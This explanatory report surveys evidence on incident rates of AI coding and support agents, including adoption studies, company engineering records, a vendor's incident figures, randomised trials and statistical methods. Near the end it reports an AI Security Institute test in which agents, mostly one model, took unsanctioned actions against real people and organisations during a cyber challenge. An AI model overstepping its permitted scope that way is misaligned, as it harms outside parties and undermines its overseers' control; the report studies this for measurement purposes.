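The higher estimate of 28.7% allows for agent use that left no visible trace. Among projects with agent files, only 61% also had visible agent commits. If the same share applies to projects that use agents but have no agent files, the 12,951 found through commits alone imply a total of about 21,220 such projects. Adding the 15,467 projects with files gives 36,687, or 28.7% of the sample. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, because nobody can observe the hidden projects.

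The researchers fixed their list of projects in August 2025, so projects added later can't explain the growth in adoption, as they might in a survey. Adoption sped up from March 2025 and again from May, slowed in the autumn and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. But measured adoption can't fall, because a project that tried an agent once and dropped it still counts as an adopter.

The main problem for calculating an incident rate is that developers can turn the traces off, which leaves them incomplete, as they were in Pinto's case. Any comparison of failures in agent-written and human-written commits would therefore count some agent failures as human ones. Agent-assisted commits are also larger, with a median of 31 added lines compared with 11 for human commits, so agents could have more failures per commit even if their code were equally reliable per line.

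Public repositories also show how unevenly people check agents' work. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, submitted for review before merging. AIDev, a public dataset, holds 930,292 pull requests from five coding agents in 116,211 repositories. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed a subset from repositories with more than 100 stars. Of the agents' pull requests that were merged, 58% were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

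Agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as human ones. Some of these may have been checked without leaving a record, since the developer who launched the agent can read its work before opening the pull request. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve, after controlling for the agent, the change and observable features of the repository. An agent's incident rate may therefore depend partly on the project it works in.

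### Projects before and after adoption

Three related studies examine what happens to a project after it adopts an agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) built on AIDev to study projects that received pull requests from various agents, with data up to November 2025. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) then divided those same projects by whether their repositories contained standing instructions for AI tools.

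All three use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopt at different dates with the change over the same months in projects that have not adopted. The comparison projects had similar histories of activity and the same main programming language. From the months without an agent, the researchers estimate what each adopter would have done anyway:

Predicted outcome = the project's usual level + the month's effect on all projects + adjustments for size, age and activity

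The estimated effect is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines of code in May and 1,200 in June, after adopting an agent. If output fell by 10% in comparable projects, the prediction for June is 900 lines and the estimated gain is 300, or 33%. This estimate is right only if, without the agent, the project would have followed the same trend as the comparable projects.

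| Projects | Adopters / comparison projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity | Duplication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | 806 / 1,380 | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% | +7%* | He and colleagues |
| Adopted an agent, no earlier AI editor | 401 / 606 | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% | +8%* | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Adopted an agent after an AI editor | 117 / 73 | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% | −1%* | Agarwal and colleagues |
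| No earlier AI editor, no instructions | 214 / shared | +38% | +48% | +24% | +53% | +15% | Denisov-Blanch and colleagues |
| No earlier AI editor, with instructions | About 180 / shared | +28% | +69% | +14% | +27% | +14% | Denisov-Blanch and colleagues |

The figures are average changes after adoption, and an asterisk marks those that chance alone could explain.

### Whether the effects last

Projects that adopted Cursor added several times as many lines of code as predicted in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings and code complexity stayed higher throughout the six months that He and colleagues tracked.

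One possible reason is that more complicated code slows later work. He and colleagues found that higher complexity and more warnings led to less new code the following month. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by only 42%. They consider it highly plausible that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction files, output remained higher. The average may therefore be a poor guide to an organisation that keeps using an agent into its second year.

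In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, projects that had not used an AI editor before kept their gains for longer. Six months after adoption, they were still adding at least 49% more lines than predicted. Differences in sampling may explain part of the contrast with Cursor. The Cursor study by He and colleagues included any project with a Cursor configuration file, even if only one person had tried the tool once. Agarwal and colleagues required at least ten pull requests from agents, which excludes projects that quickly gave up and probably raises the average gain.

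Projects that already used an AI editor had a short-lived increase in output, but by the sixth month their output was well below the prediction. This group is small, and two months before the first agent pull request its complexity was already higher than predicted. The agents can't have caused that earlier increase, so they may not have caused all of the later one. Agarwal and colleagues describe such early differences as concerning, but not widespread enough to show that the method's main assumption had failed.

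### Projects with and without instructions for agents

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for instructions such as coding standards, rules for the agent's behaviour and descriptions of the project's design. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without these instructions and by 27% in projects with them, which suggests that a few pages of instructions might roughly halve the increase.

The evidence for this is weak. The two estimates are imprecise, and if they are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' complexity after adoption is about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1 (no difference). This interval is approximate because the groups share comparison projects. The results also don't fully agree with the original study. Lines added rose by 77% across all projects without an earlier AI editor, but by only 48% and 69% in the two groups that make up nearly all of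 them. An overall average would normally lie between the two, so the estimates may be sensitive to how the researchers set up the model.

Even if the difference is real, the instructions might not have caused it. Across the whole sample, projects with instructions had a median of 174 stars and those without had a median of 55, and more established projects may have better engineering habits. The researchers also recorded the instructions in November 2025, at the end of the period, so some projects may have added them only after adopting an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

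### Why poorer code is not an incident

All three studies measure quality with SonarQube, a program that examines source code without running it. A static-analysis warning marks a possible problem with reliability, security or maintenance, and some warnings are false alarms. Cognitive complexity estimates how hard the code is for a person to understand. Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other parts of the code base.

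None of these measures records an event in production. The invented shop's faulty delivery calculation could be three short lines that trigger no warning, and a long, tangled function might run for years without failing or never run at all.

The totals for warnings and complexity also grow with the code base. Once He and colleagues accounted for size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to have come from the added code. The remaining increase in complexity could lead to incidents, since reviewers are more likely to miss a fault in code they find hard to follow. But none of the three studies links its measures to outages, data loss or any other harm.

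### From open source to company systems

The projects in these studies also differ from most company systems. The median project that adopted Cursor had three contributors and 51 stars. Many open-source projects are libraries or tools with no live service, so a fault may appear only in the systems where they are installed, and the project may never record it.

He and colleagues also expect that companies may keep using a frustrating tool for longer than volunteers, who can drop it at once, because a company may have paid for training and told its staff to use it. They expect companies to be more likely to require code review and automated tests, which could catch faults before release. Robbes and colleagues add that employers often pay for agents, so use in industry is probably heavier. Heavier use would raise exposure and stricter checks would lower the incident rate, but the open-source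 data can't show which effect is larger.

The evidence from private code is limited to how companies configure their agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that two-thirds of 441 private repositories from 27 companies had no recognised instructions for AI tools. Over about 14 months, developers committed 74% of the existing instruction files once and never changed them. An agent in its second year may therefore be following instructions written for an older version of the code. The researchers did not measure code quality or incidents, so whether outdated instructions lead to failures remains unknown.

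## Engineering records from inside companies

A company's own engineering records can show which developers used AI in which month, what they changed, and which failures reached customers. Outsiders rarely see all three. The most careful study of these records covers a single company and has detailed data on use but none on incidents. A vendor of software for tracking engineering work counts its customers' incidents, but its comparison is much less rigorous. Some of its published figures are also hard to reconcile.

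### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company e-mailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which is not named, sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. It shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

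Unlike the surveys, this study follows the same people over time, starting before most of them used AI. Logs from two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, show who used AI each month. Developers used Cursor at first, but Claude Code became dominant soon after it arrived in mid-2025. The share of pull requests that the company attributes to AI rose from almost none to about 90%. The logs count any use of the tools, even a single accepted line in Cursor, so the results describe AI coding in general and not only agents.

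Output doubled, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by a factor of 2.3, so changes in staff don't explain the rise. Developers also weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

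The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level. If each pull request had carried the same risk as before, the company would have had about three times as many incidents, even with AI tools as reliable as its people. Spotify reports similar growth. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify then reviewed its reliability controls, including its testing and its ability to roll back changes.

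### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

AI may not have caused all of this growth, since the company had also set a public target and created hundreds of new repositories. To isolate AI's effect, He et al. use staggered difference-in-differences, as the open-source studies do, but apply it to individual developers. Of the 564 developers with enough data, 451 started using AI at various dates and 113 never appear in the tool logs.

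Suppose Anna starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30. Over the same months Ben, who doesn't use AI, goes from 10 to 12. Anna's output rose by a factor of 1.5 and Ben's by a factor of 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the method attributes a 25% gain to AI. The method compares each developer's output with their own past output, so Anna's higher starting level doesn't affect the result. This matters because early adopters already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI.

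A regression makes this comparison for all developers at once and accounts for anything that changed across the company in a given month, such as a holiday, the new target or the release of a better model.

The researchers found no upward trend in adopters' output in the months before adoption, which supports the method's assumption that their output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' if they hadn't adopted AI. The researchers can't rule out that some people adopted AI in the same month that they decided to work harder, but extra days of activity account for at most a fifth of the increase in output. The average developer was active on 14.1 days a month before the target and 15.2 by April 2026.

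Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 12%, and output kept rising as their total use grew. The study's main estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, these two effects together raised output to 1.46 times what would be expected without AI. The rest of the rise to 2.09 reflects a trend that all developers shared. The 1.46 estimate is uncertain because people who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly result from high output.

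In a less strict version of the model, output was 1.51 times the expected level three months after adoption and 1.99 times after nine months. A three-month pilot to measure incidents would therefore miss much of the growth in exposure.

### Stricter comparisons give smaller estimates

A known weakness of the regression is that it can compare new adopters with people who already use AI. Suppose a third developer, Carla, adopted AI in May and is still getting faster, so that her output rises by a factor of 1.3 while Anna's rises by 1.5. Using Carla as the comparison shrinks Anna's estimated gain from 25% to 15%, because the method subtracts a rise that AI helped to cause. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not adopted yet. He and colleagues tried two of them, Callaway–Sant'Anna and Borusyak imputation.

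| Method | Average rise in a developer's monthly pull requests after adoption |
|---|---|
| Basic regression, with one adjustment for all months after the target | 42% |
| The same, leaving out developers who never adopted | 45% |
| The same as the basic regression, but also counting AI-labelled pull requests as use | 51% |
| Regression with a separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
| The same, in a version that keeps months with no pull requests | 27% |
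| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 18%* |
| Borusyak imputation | 14%* |

The percentages are converted from the published coefficients, and an asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. All but one of the percentages are below the main estimate of a 46% rise, partly because they average developers' early months with AI together with later ones.

Removing comparisons like Carla should, if anything, have raised the estimate, but it fell. He and colleagues explain that output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, even among people who had not yet adopted AI, and that the newer methods treat this shared rise as a time trend rather than an effect of AI. They argue that this understates AI's effect. They may be right, particularly since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-authored. But the target or the company's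 new automatic approvals could also have raised everyone's output, in which case the lower figures would be more accurate. The evidence that AI raised output is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

The company also offered unusually good conditions, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, output rose by only 12%, which could be due to chance. An organisation whose agents work mainly on old systems may see much less growth in exposure.

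A far larger study also found that engineers produced more when they used AI more. *GitHub Copilot and developer productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) related weekly AI use to output for 16,223 engineers at Microsoft. According to He and colleagues, engineers produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Comparing each engineer's weeks removes fixed differences between people, but a busy week could raise both AI use and output. Weekly comparisons would also work poorly for incidents, because a fault that an engineer merges in a week of heavy AI use may surface in a week of light use.

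### Fewer changes get a human review

At the company with the doubling target, the number of reviewers grew by half while pull requests tripled, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically.

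The human reviews that remained were often brief. Reviewers wrote comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and still approved about half without comment. Pull requests with a written human review also took longer to merge. The slowest tenth of these took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before AI use took off, more than 114 at the peak, and more than 73 in 2026.

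These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests about tripled. The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew to roughly nine times what it had been. The number of reviews with written comments also rose, by about two-thirds, but they covered a smaller share of the work.

Whether this makes incidents more likely depends on which problems human reviewers used to catch and how many of those the automated reviewers catch now. Any extra risk may also affect code written by hand. Pull requests with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. An overloaded reviewer could therefore miss a fault in a colleague's handwritten change. A narrow attribution rule would not attribute the resulting incident to an agent, although it might not have happened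 without the volume of AI-written code.

### Why reverts are a poor substitute for incidents

He and colleagues had no incident data, so they looked for signs of trouble in the code history, mainly reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly as AI use grew, and it did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that counting reverts misses incidents.

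Many incidents end without a revert. If a faulty delivery calculation breaks the invented shop's checkout, an engineer might revert the change. She could also correct the formula in a new pull request, switch the feature off in a settings panel, or redeploy last week's version, none of which would count as a revert. If an agent deletes customer records with a database command, there is no pull request to revert. Some reverts also have nothing to do with incidents, as when a team withdraws a working feature because marketing has postponed the launch.

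The number of reverts can stay the same while incidents rise. If a company makes 10 reverts a year because of incidents, and half of its incidents end in a revert, it has 20 incidents a year. If changes then become larger and harder to undo, and only 30% of incidents end in a revert, the same 10 reverts correspond to about 33 incidents.

Teams at the company may have switched from undoing faulty changes to repairing them. In the study's model, the level of AI use in April 2026 corresponds to a 2.6-fold increase in bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. Such a switch would produce this pattern, but so would using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers did not have the company's issue tracker, which might have distinguished the two.

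The researchers checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request. Developers did so more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened more new-feature pull requests, by nearly the same amount, which suggests they were simply busier. The test is crude, though, because developers opened such a fix after 45.5% of pull requests in any case.

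The delay between a fault and its revert also makes a growing company look safer. The company's pull requests grew by about 9% a month on average in the year or so to April 2026. If a fault takes three months to surface, the revert falls in a month with about 29% more pull requests than the month when the fault was introduced. Dividing one month's reverts by the same month's pull requests then gives a rate about 22% too low. The same bias affects incidents per pull request wherever output is rising.

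In the same study, AI-labelled pull requests made after the target date were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This result is about how often AI-labelled pull requests undo earlier work, and it does not show that developers undo AI-written changes less often.

Failed builds are no better as a substitute, because they mostly reflect problems found before release. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software teams. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, CircleCI's 2026 analysis of 28 million runs found that 70.8% of those on main branches succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and that teams took 72 minutes on average to recover from a failure. A test that stops a faulty change is closer to a near miss than to a production incident. More failures could mean worse code or better tests, and better tests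 could reduce incidents.

### A vendor's incident counts

The April 2026 edition of Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* uses two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, including data from incident-management systems, code repositories, task trackers and AI tools. Faros sells software that tracks engineering work and helps companies control their use of AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problems the report describes.

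For each team, Faros finds the two quarters with the lowest AI adoption and the two with the highest, then calculates how much each measure changed between them. Suppose the share of a team's developers who use AI each week rises steadily from 5% to 75% over eight quarters. Faros would compare the team's first two quarters with its last two, about eighteen months later.

Comparing a team with its own past removes fixed differences between teams, but this calculation doesn't subtract changes that would have happened without AI. Over eighteen months, a team may gain customers, take over an unreliable service, or start logging failures that it used to resolve in chat. All of these would count towards the apparent effect of AI.

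Faros reports a measure only if at least six companies supply data for it and its correlation with AI use is statistically significant. Teams in the same company usually share an incident system and rules about what to log, so a policy change at one company could move the overall result, even though six companies may have hundreds of teams between them. Leaving out results that are not significant also tends to exaggerate effects, because noisy estimates are more likely to reach significance when chance has made them too large.

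The results are also an imperfect guide to agents. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, but Faros counts only those that an agent wrote and submitted without a person initiating the work. Many more would count under the broader definition of an agent. The share of AI-generated code that developers accept rose from 20% to 60%, which Faros attributes largely to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code now applying changes directly in agent mode. The incident figures therefore describe teams whose developers direct AI tools, some of which are agents, and provide little evidence about agents that start work on their own.

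### An increase of 243% or of 36%

Faros found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% between low and high adoption, while monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%. The April edition describes the 242.7% as a more than threefold rise in the probability of an incident for each merged pull request. In a later summary, Faros explains that the figure is a ratio, not a probability, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and not every incident comes from the latest merge.

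The three figures also don't fit together easily, as a simple check shows (the calculation is not Faros's own). If a team has the same number of developers in both periods, then its pull requests rise by 16.2% and its incidents by 57.9%:

Change in incidents per pull request = 1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36

That is an increase of about 36%, not 242.7%, and changes in team size can't plausibly explain the difference. For incidents to rise by only 57.9% while incidents per pull request rise by 242.7%, the total number of pull requests would have to fall by 54%. Since each developer merged 16.2% more, the number of developers would have to fall by about 60%. Such a fall in pull requests is hard to believe, because the number of completed tasks with a linked pull request rose by 210% per team.

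The figures may come from different groups of companies, because the six-company minimum applies to each measure separately. A company that supplies monthly incident counts but no usable code records could contribute to one figure and not the other.

Averaging could also produce the gap, even within one group of teams. Faros calculates a percentage change for each team. If it then averages those changes, a few unusual teams can dominate the result for the ratio. Consider ten invented teams:

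| | Incidents | Pull requests | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine ordinary teams | +50% | +25% | +20% |
| One team that is winding down a product | +100% | −90% | +1,900% |
| Average of the ten changes | +55% | +13.5% | +208% |

The averages for incidents and pull requests imply that the ratio rises by about 37%, but the average change in the ratio is 208%. One team in ten produces this gap, which is close to the pattern in Faros's figures. The median team's increase is 20%. Faros excluded outliers, which would probably remove a team this extreme, but a larger number of milder cases could have a similar effect.

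The 36% is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect either, because it assumes that the figures cover the same teams and comes from the same comparison, which had no control group. But the check is reason enough not to multiply a company's own incident rate by the published 3.4.

The change in incident rate also depends on the denominator. Average pull request size grew by 51.3%, so the same rough division gives about 10% fewer incidents per changed line. Deployments fell by 11.7% in the tenth of the dataset that records them, which would mean about 79% more incidents per deployment. Faros plans to examine in future editions whether the larger pull requests account for most of the decline in quality.

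### The later figure of 14.5%

Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) summarises the company's next report, *The Speed Trap*, which analyses the most recent twelve months of telemetry. Incidents per pull request rose by 14.5% and monthly incidents by 125.4%. Merges that neither a person nor software had reviewed rose by 76.3%, compared with 31.3% in the April edition.

The two incident figures are compatible if the number of pull requests nearly doubled, since 2.254 ÷ 1.145 is about 1.97. Growth on that scale is plausible, because output per developer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. Most of the additional incidents would then come from the larger number of changes rather than from a higher risk per change. Even if the rate per change hardly moved, the larger number of changes could also explain why 78% of 200 technology leaders said that production incidents had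 increased when surveyed by the software company New Relic, in a result that Faros cites.

Faros interprets the fall from 242.7% to 14.5% as a sign that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. But both figures are increases, so neither shows that changes became safer than at the start of the comparison. If the later comparison starts from a period when teams already used AI heavily, the 14.5% comes on top of the earlier rise. If a few unusual teams inflated the April figure, quality may never have deteriorated so sharply.

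### Figures credited to DORA

The 242.7% figure comes from Faros, not from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), Google's research programme on software delivery. The web article *AI coding agents are shipping more code* credits DORA's 2025 report with finding that incidents per pull request rose significantly in teams that used coding agents heavily, but that description fits Faros's telemetry. DORA's report draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, so it does not measure incidents per pull request from company systems. Faros advertises its results as contradicting DORA's, because it found the same decline in quality at companies with strong engineering practices.

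### What would reconcile the two sources

A flat share of reverts and a rising number of incidents per pull request could both be real if teams now end fewer of their incidents with a revert. How large that shift must be depends on which increase one accepts:

| Rise in incidents per pull request | Fall in reverts per incident needed to keep reverts per pull request constant |
|---|---|
| 14.5% | 13% |
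| 36% | 26% |
| 242.7% | 71% |

A fall of 13% or even 26% is easy to imagine at a company that merges larger changes and can write repairs quickly with AI, but a fall of 71% would require a drastic change in how teams respond to failures. The revert data are therefore much easier to reconcile with the smaller figures. The companies may also differ, since one firm with generous budgets and many new repositories may not resemble the average Faros customer.

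The most direct test would use the incident log of the company that He and colleagues studied, if it keeps one. Researchers could combine the log with the pull-request history to calculate incidents per merged change before and after adoption, and to count how many incidents ended in a revert. If incidents per change had also stayed flat, reverts would look like a reasonable substitute for incidents, at least at that company, but if incidents had risen, the flat revert rate would have been misleading.

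Faros could resolve much of the uncertainty with the kind of data it already collects. It would need to follow the same teams, all with both code and incident records in both periods, and publish their total incidents and pull requests, the median team's change and the number of companies. It could also compare each team with others whose AI use had not yet changed during the same months, as He and colleagues did for developers.

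### Customer support and back-office work

All of these records come from software engineering, where version control keeps a dated copy of every change. A company that uses agents in customer support could measure exposure by the number of conversations and treat reopened cases, reversed refunds or complaints as signs of incidents, much as engineers use reverts. Like reverts, these signs would miss some incidents, and for similar reasons. A customer who gets a wrong answer may move to a competitor without reopening the case, and a customer who receives too large a refund may not complain.

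Coding and support agents are also checked differently. A coding agent's change normally goes through tests and perhaps a review before it reaches production, while a support agent's reply can reach the customer within seconds, unless the agent only drafts replies for staff. A flat revert rate in software is therefore weak evidence about an agent that issues refunds.

He and colleagues cite *Generative AI at Work* (2025) as evidence on customer support. In it, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the largest productivity gains among less experienced workers, but a worker who handles more cases an hour may cause more incidents, fewer or the same number. Errors in back-office work may also take much longer to appear. If an agent enters invoices under the wrong tax code, the company may not find out until its annual audit, after a six-month study has ended.

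## Randomised trials and controlled tests

In the engineering records, people mostly chose when to start using AI, so researchers had to separate its effect from the habits of the people who adopted it. A randomised trial avoids this problem because researchers assign the tool at random. Laboratory tests of agents have a different advantage, because the testers know exactly how many times each agent ran.

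### What random assignment adds

Suppose the invented online shop picks 50 of its 100 engineers at random and gives them a coding agent. Both groups should then have similar numbers of careful engineers, newcomers and people who maintain the payment system. If the group with the agent has clearly more incidents, the cause is either the agent or chance, and a statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The comparison needs only the two totals, so nobody has to decide whether the agent caused any particular incident.

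Most trials measure speed or the quality of the work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on one task and estimated that AI features made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Code from an exercise like this doesn't normally reach customers, so it can't cause a production incident. Cui and colleagues ran a far larger experiment at three companies, giving some developers the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, it covered 4,867 people for two to eight months, and those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks a week. Its only measure of quality was the share of builds that succeeded. That share fell at one company but did not differ overall and, like CircleCI's figures, is a poor guide to incidents.

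Trials in customer service come closer to the amount of agent use needed to study incidents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba that covered 680,676 chats. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while the 345 in the control group handled all their chats themselves. At the invented company's first-year rate of 0.15 incidents per 1,000 sessions, that many chats would produce about 100 incidents across the two groups, enough for a rough comparison. But the trial lasted only 17 days, in August 2024, and Alibaba gave the system to everyone the next day, so nobody could later compare workers who had supervised an agent for six months with workers who had not.

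An earlier Alibaba trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), covered 5,940 workers and about 2.56 million chats over four weeks. It tested an assistant that suggested replies to the worker, not an agent. Customers rated only about 15% of the chats, so ratings would miss many errors.

### METR's two trials with developers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran its first trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

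The tools in that trial, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current agents. The developers' estimates may stay relevant for longer. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. People who misjudge a tool's effect on work they have just done may also misjudge it in a survey about the past year.

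METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In the raw results (METR, 2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR believes AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures only very weak evidence of how much.

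One reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

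The other reason is that time became hard to measure. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran, and some used several agents at once, so nobody could say exactly how long a single task took.

The same kind of selection could distort a trial that counted incidents. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial recalls withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. Those may well be the tasks in which a fault would do the most harm. A trial could assign AI by developer instead of by task, which would give developers less reason to withhold tasks, but METR expects that even more people would then refuse to join. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, which might help to measure speed but would leave less time for faults to surface.

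Both trials were also much too small to measure incidents. If each task ended in one merged change, the invented company's first-year rate of 0.75 incidents per 1,000 merged changes would mean about 0.2 incidents in 246 tasks and about 0.6 in 800.

### Whether later developers struggle with AI-assisted code

Some faults may appear only when another person changes the code. Borg and colleagues tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others without one. In the second phase, 75 new developers extended that code without AI. They were randomly assigned code written with an assistant (40 people) or without one (35).

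The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. The 37-minute gap could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Measures of code quality did not differ significantly either.

The experiment can't establish that AI-assisted code is just as easy to maintain. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Timing was a problem here too, because about half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers had to rely largely on their own estimates.

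Random assignment also covered only part of the experiment. It made the two groups of later developers comparable, but the developers who wrote the original code chose whether to use AI, and those who used it included more Java beginners. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a working solution. If people who received confusing code gave up more often, the results would understate how hard that code was to work with.

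The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and no participant left the whole task to an autonomous agent. More recent research does cover agents. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) concludes that agent-written code is less maintainable overall, but it measures maintainability by how well another agent can build on the code, which may not match a person's experience. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices using agents submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well. A developer who doesn't understand the code may take longer to fix it when it fails, so agents could make incidents more severe without making them more frequent.

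### A test with a known number of runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes the kind of count that companies rarely publish. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

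A Wilson interval shows how far chance could have moved this share. It contains every true rate that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed share x in n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With x = 0.082 and n = 122, this gives (0.0977 ± 0.0512) ÷ 1.0315, or about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The average depends heavily on which models AISI ran most. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 came from Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs must have used Mythos 5.

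| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they assume that the runs were independent. Earlier runs influenced some later ones, and AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours.

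The conditions also differed greatly from ordinary company use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. The task was a hard security challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible to complete within the permitted scope. AISI says the models are not commercially available in these configurations and that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. By contrast, most of the company agents Pan and colleagues studied take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

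Unsanctioned actions also differ from production incidents. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, so many of them are closer to near misses. But the count leaves out failures that matter to a company, such as a wrong refund or a broken checkout. The 8.2% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on a company's incident rate.

The figure may be even less typical because AISI was prompted to examine these 122 runs closely by a security alert that revealed a problem in one of them. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and the share across all of them could be much lower.

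### What a clean record can rule out

Many companies will test an agent and see no incidents at all. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out what such a result can exclude. If each run carries a risk p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

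(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. At that risk, a company that ran the agent 40,000 times a year could expect 400 incidents a year.

| Clean independent runs | Highest risk still compatible |
|---|---|
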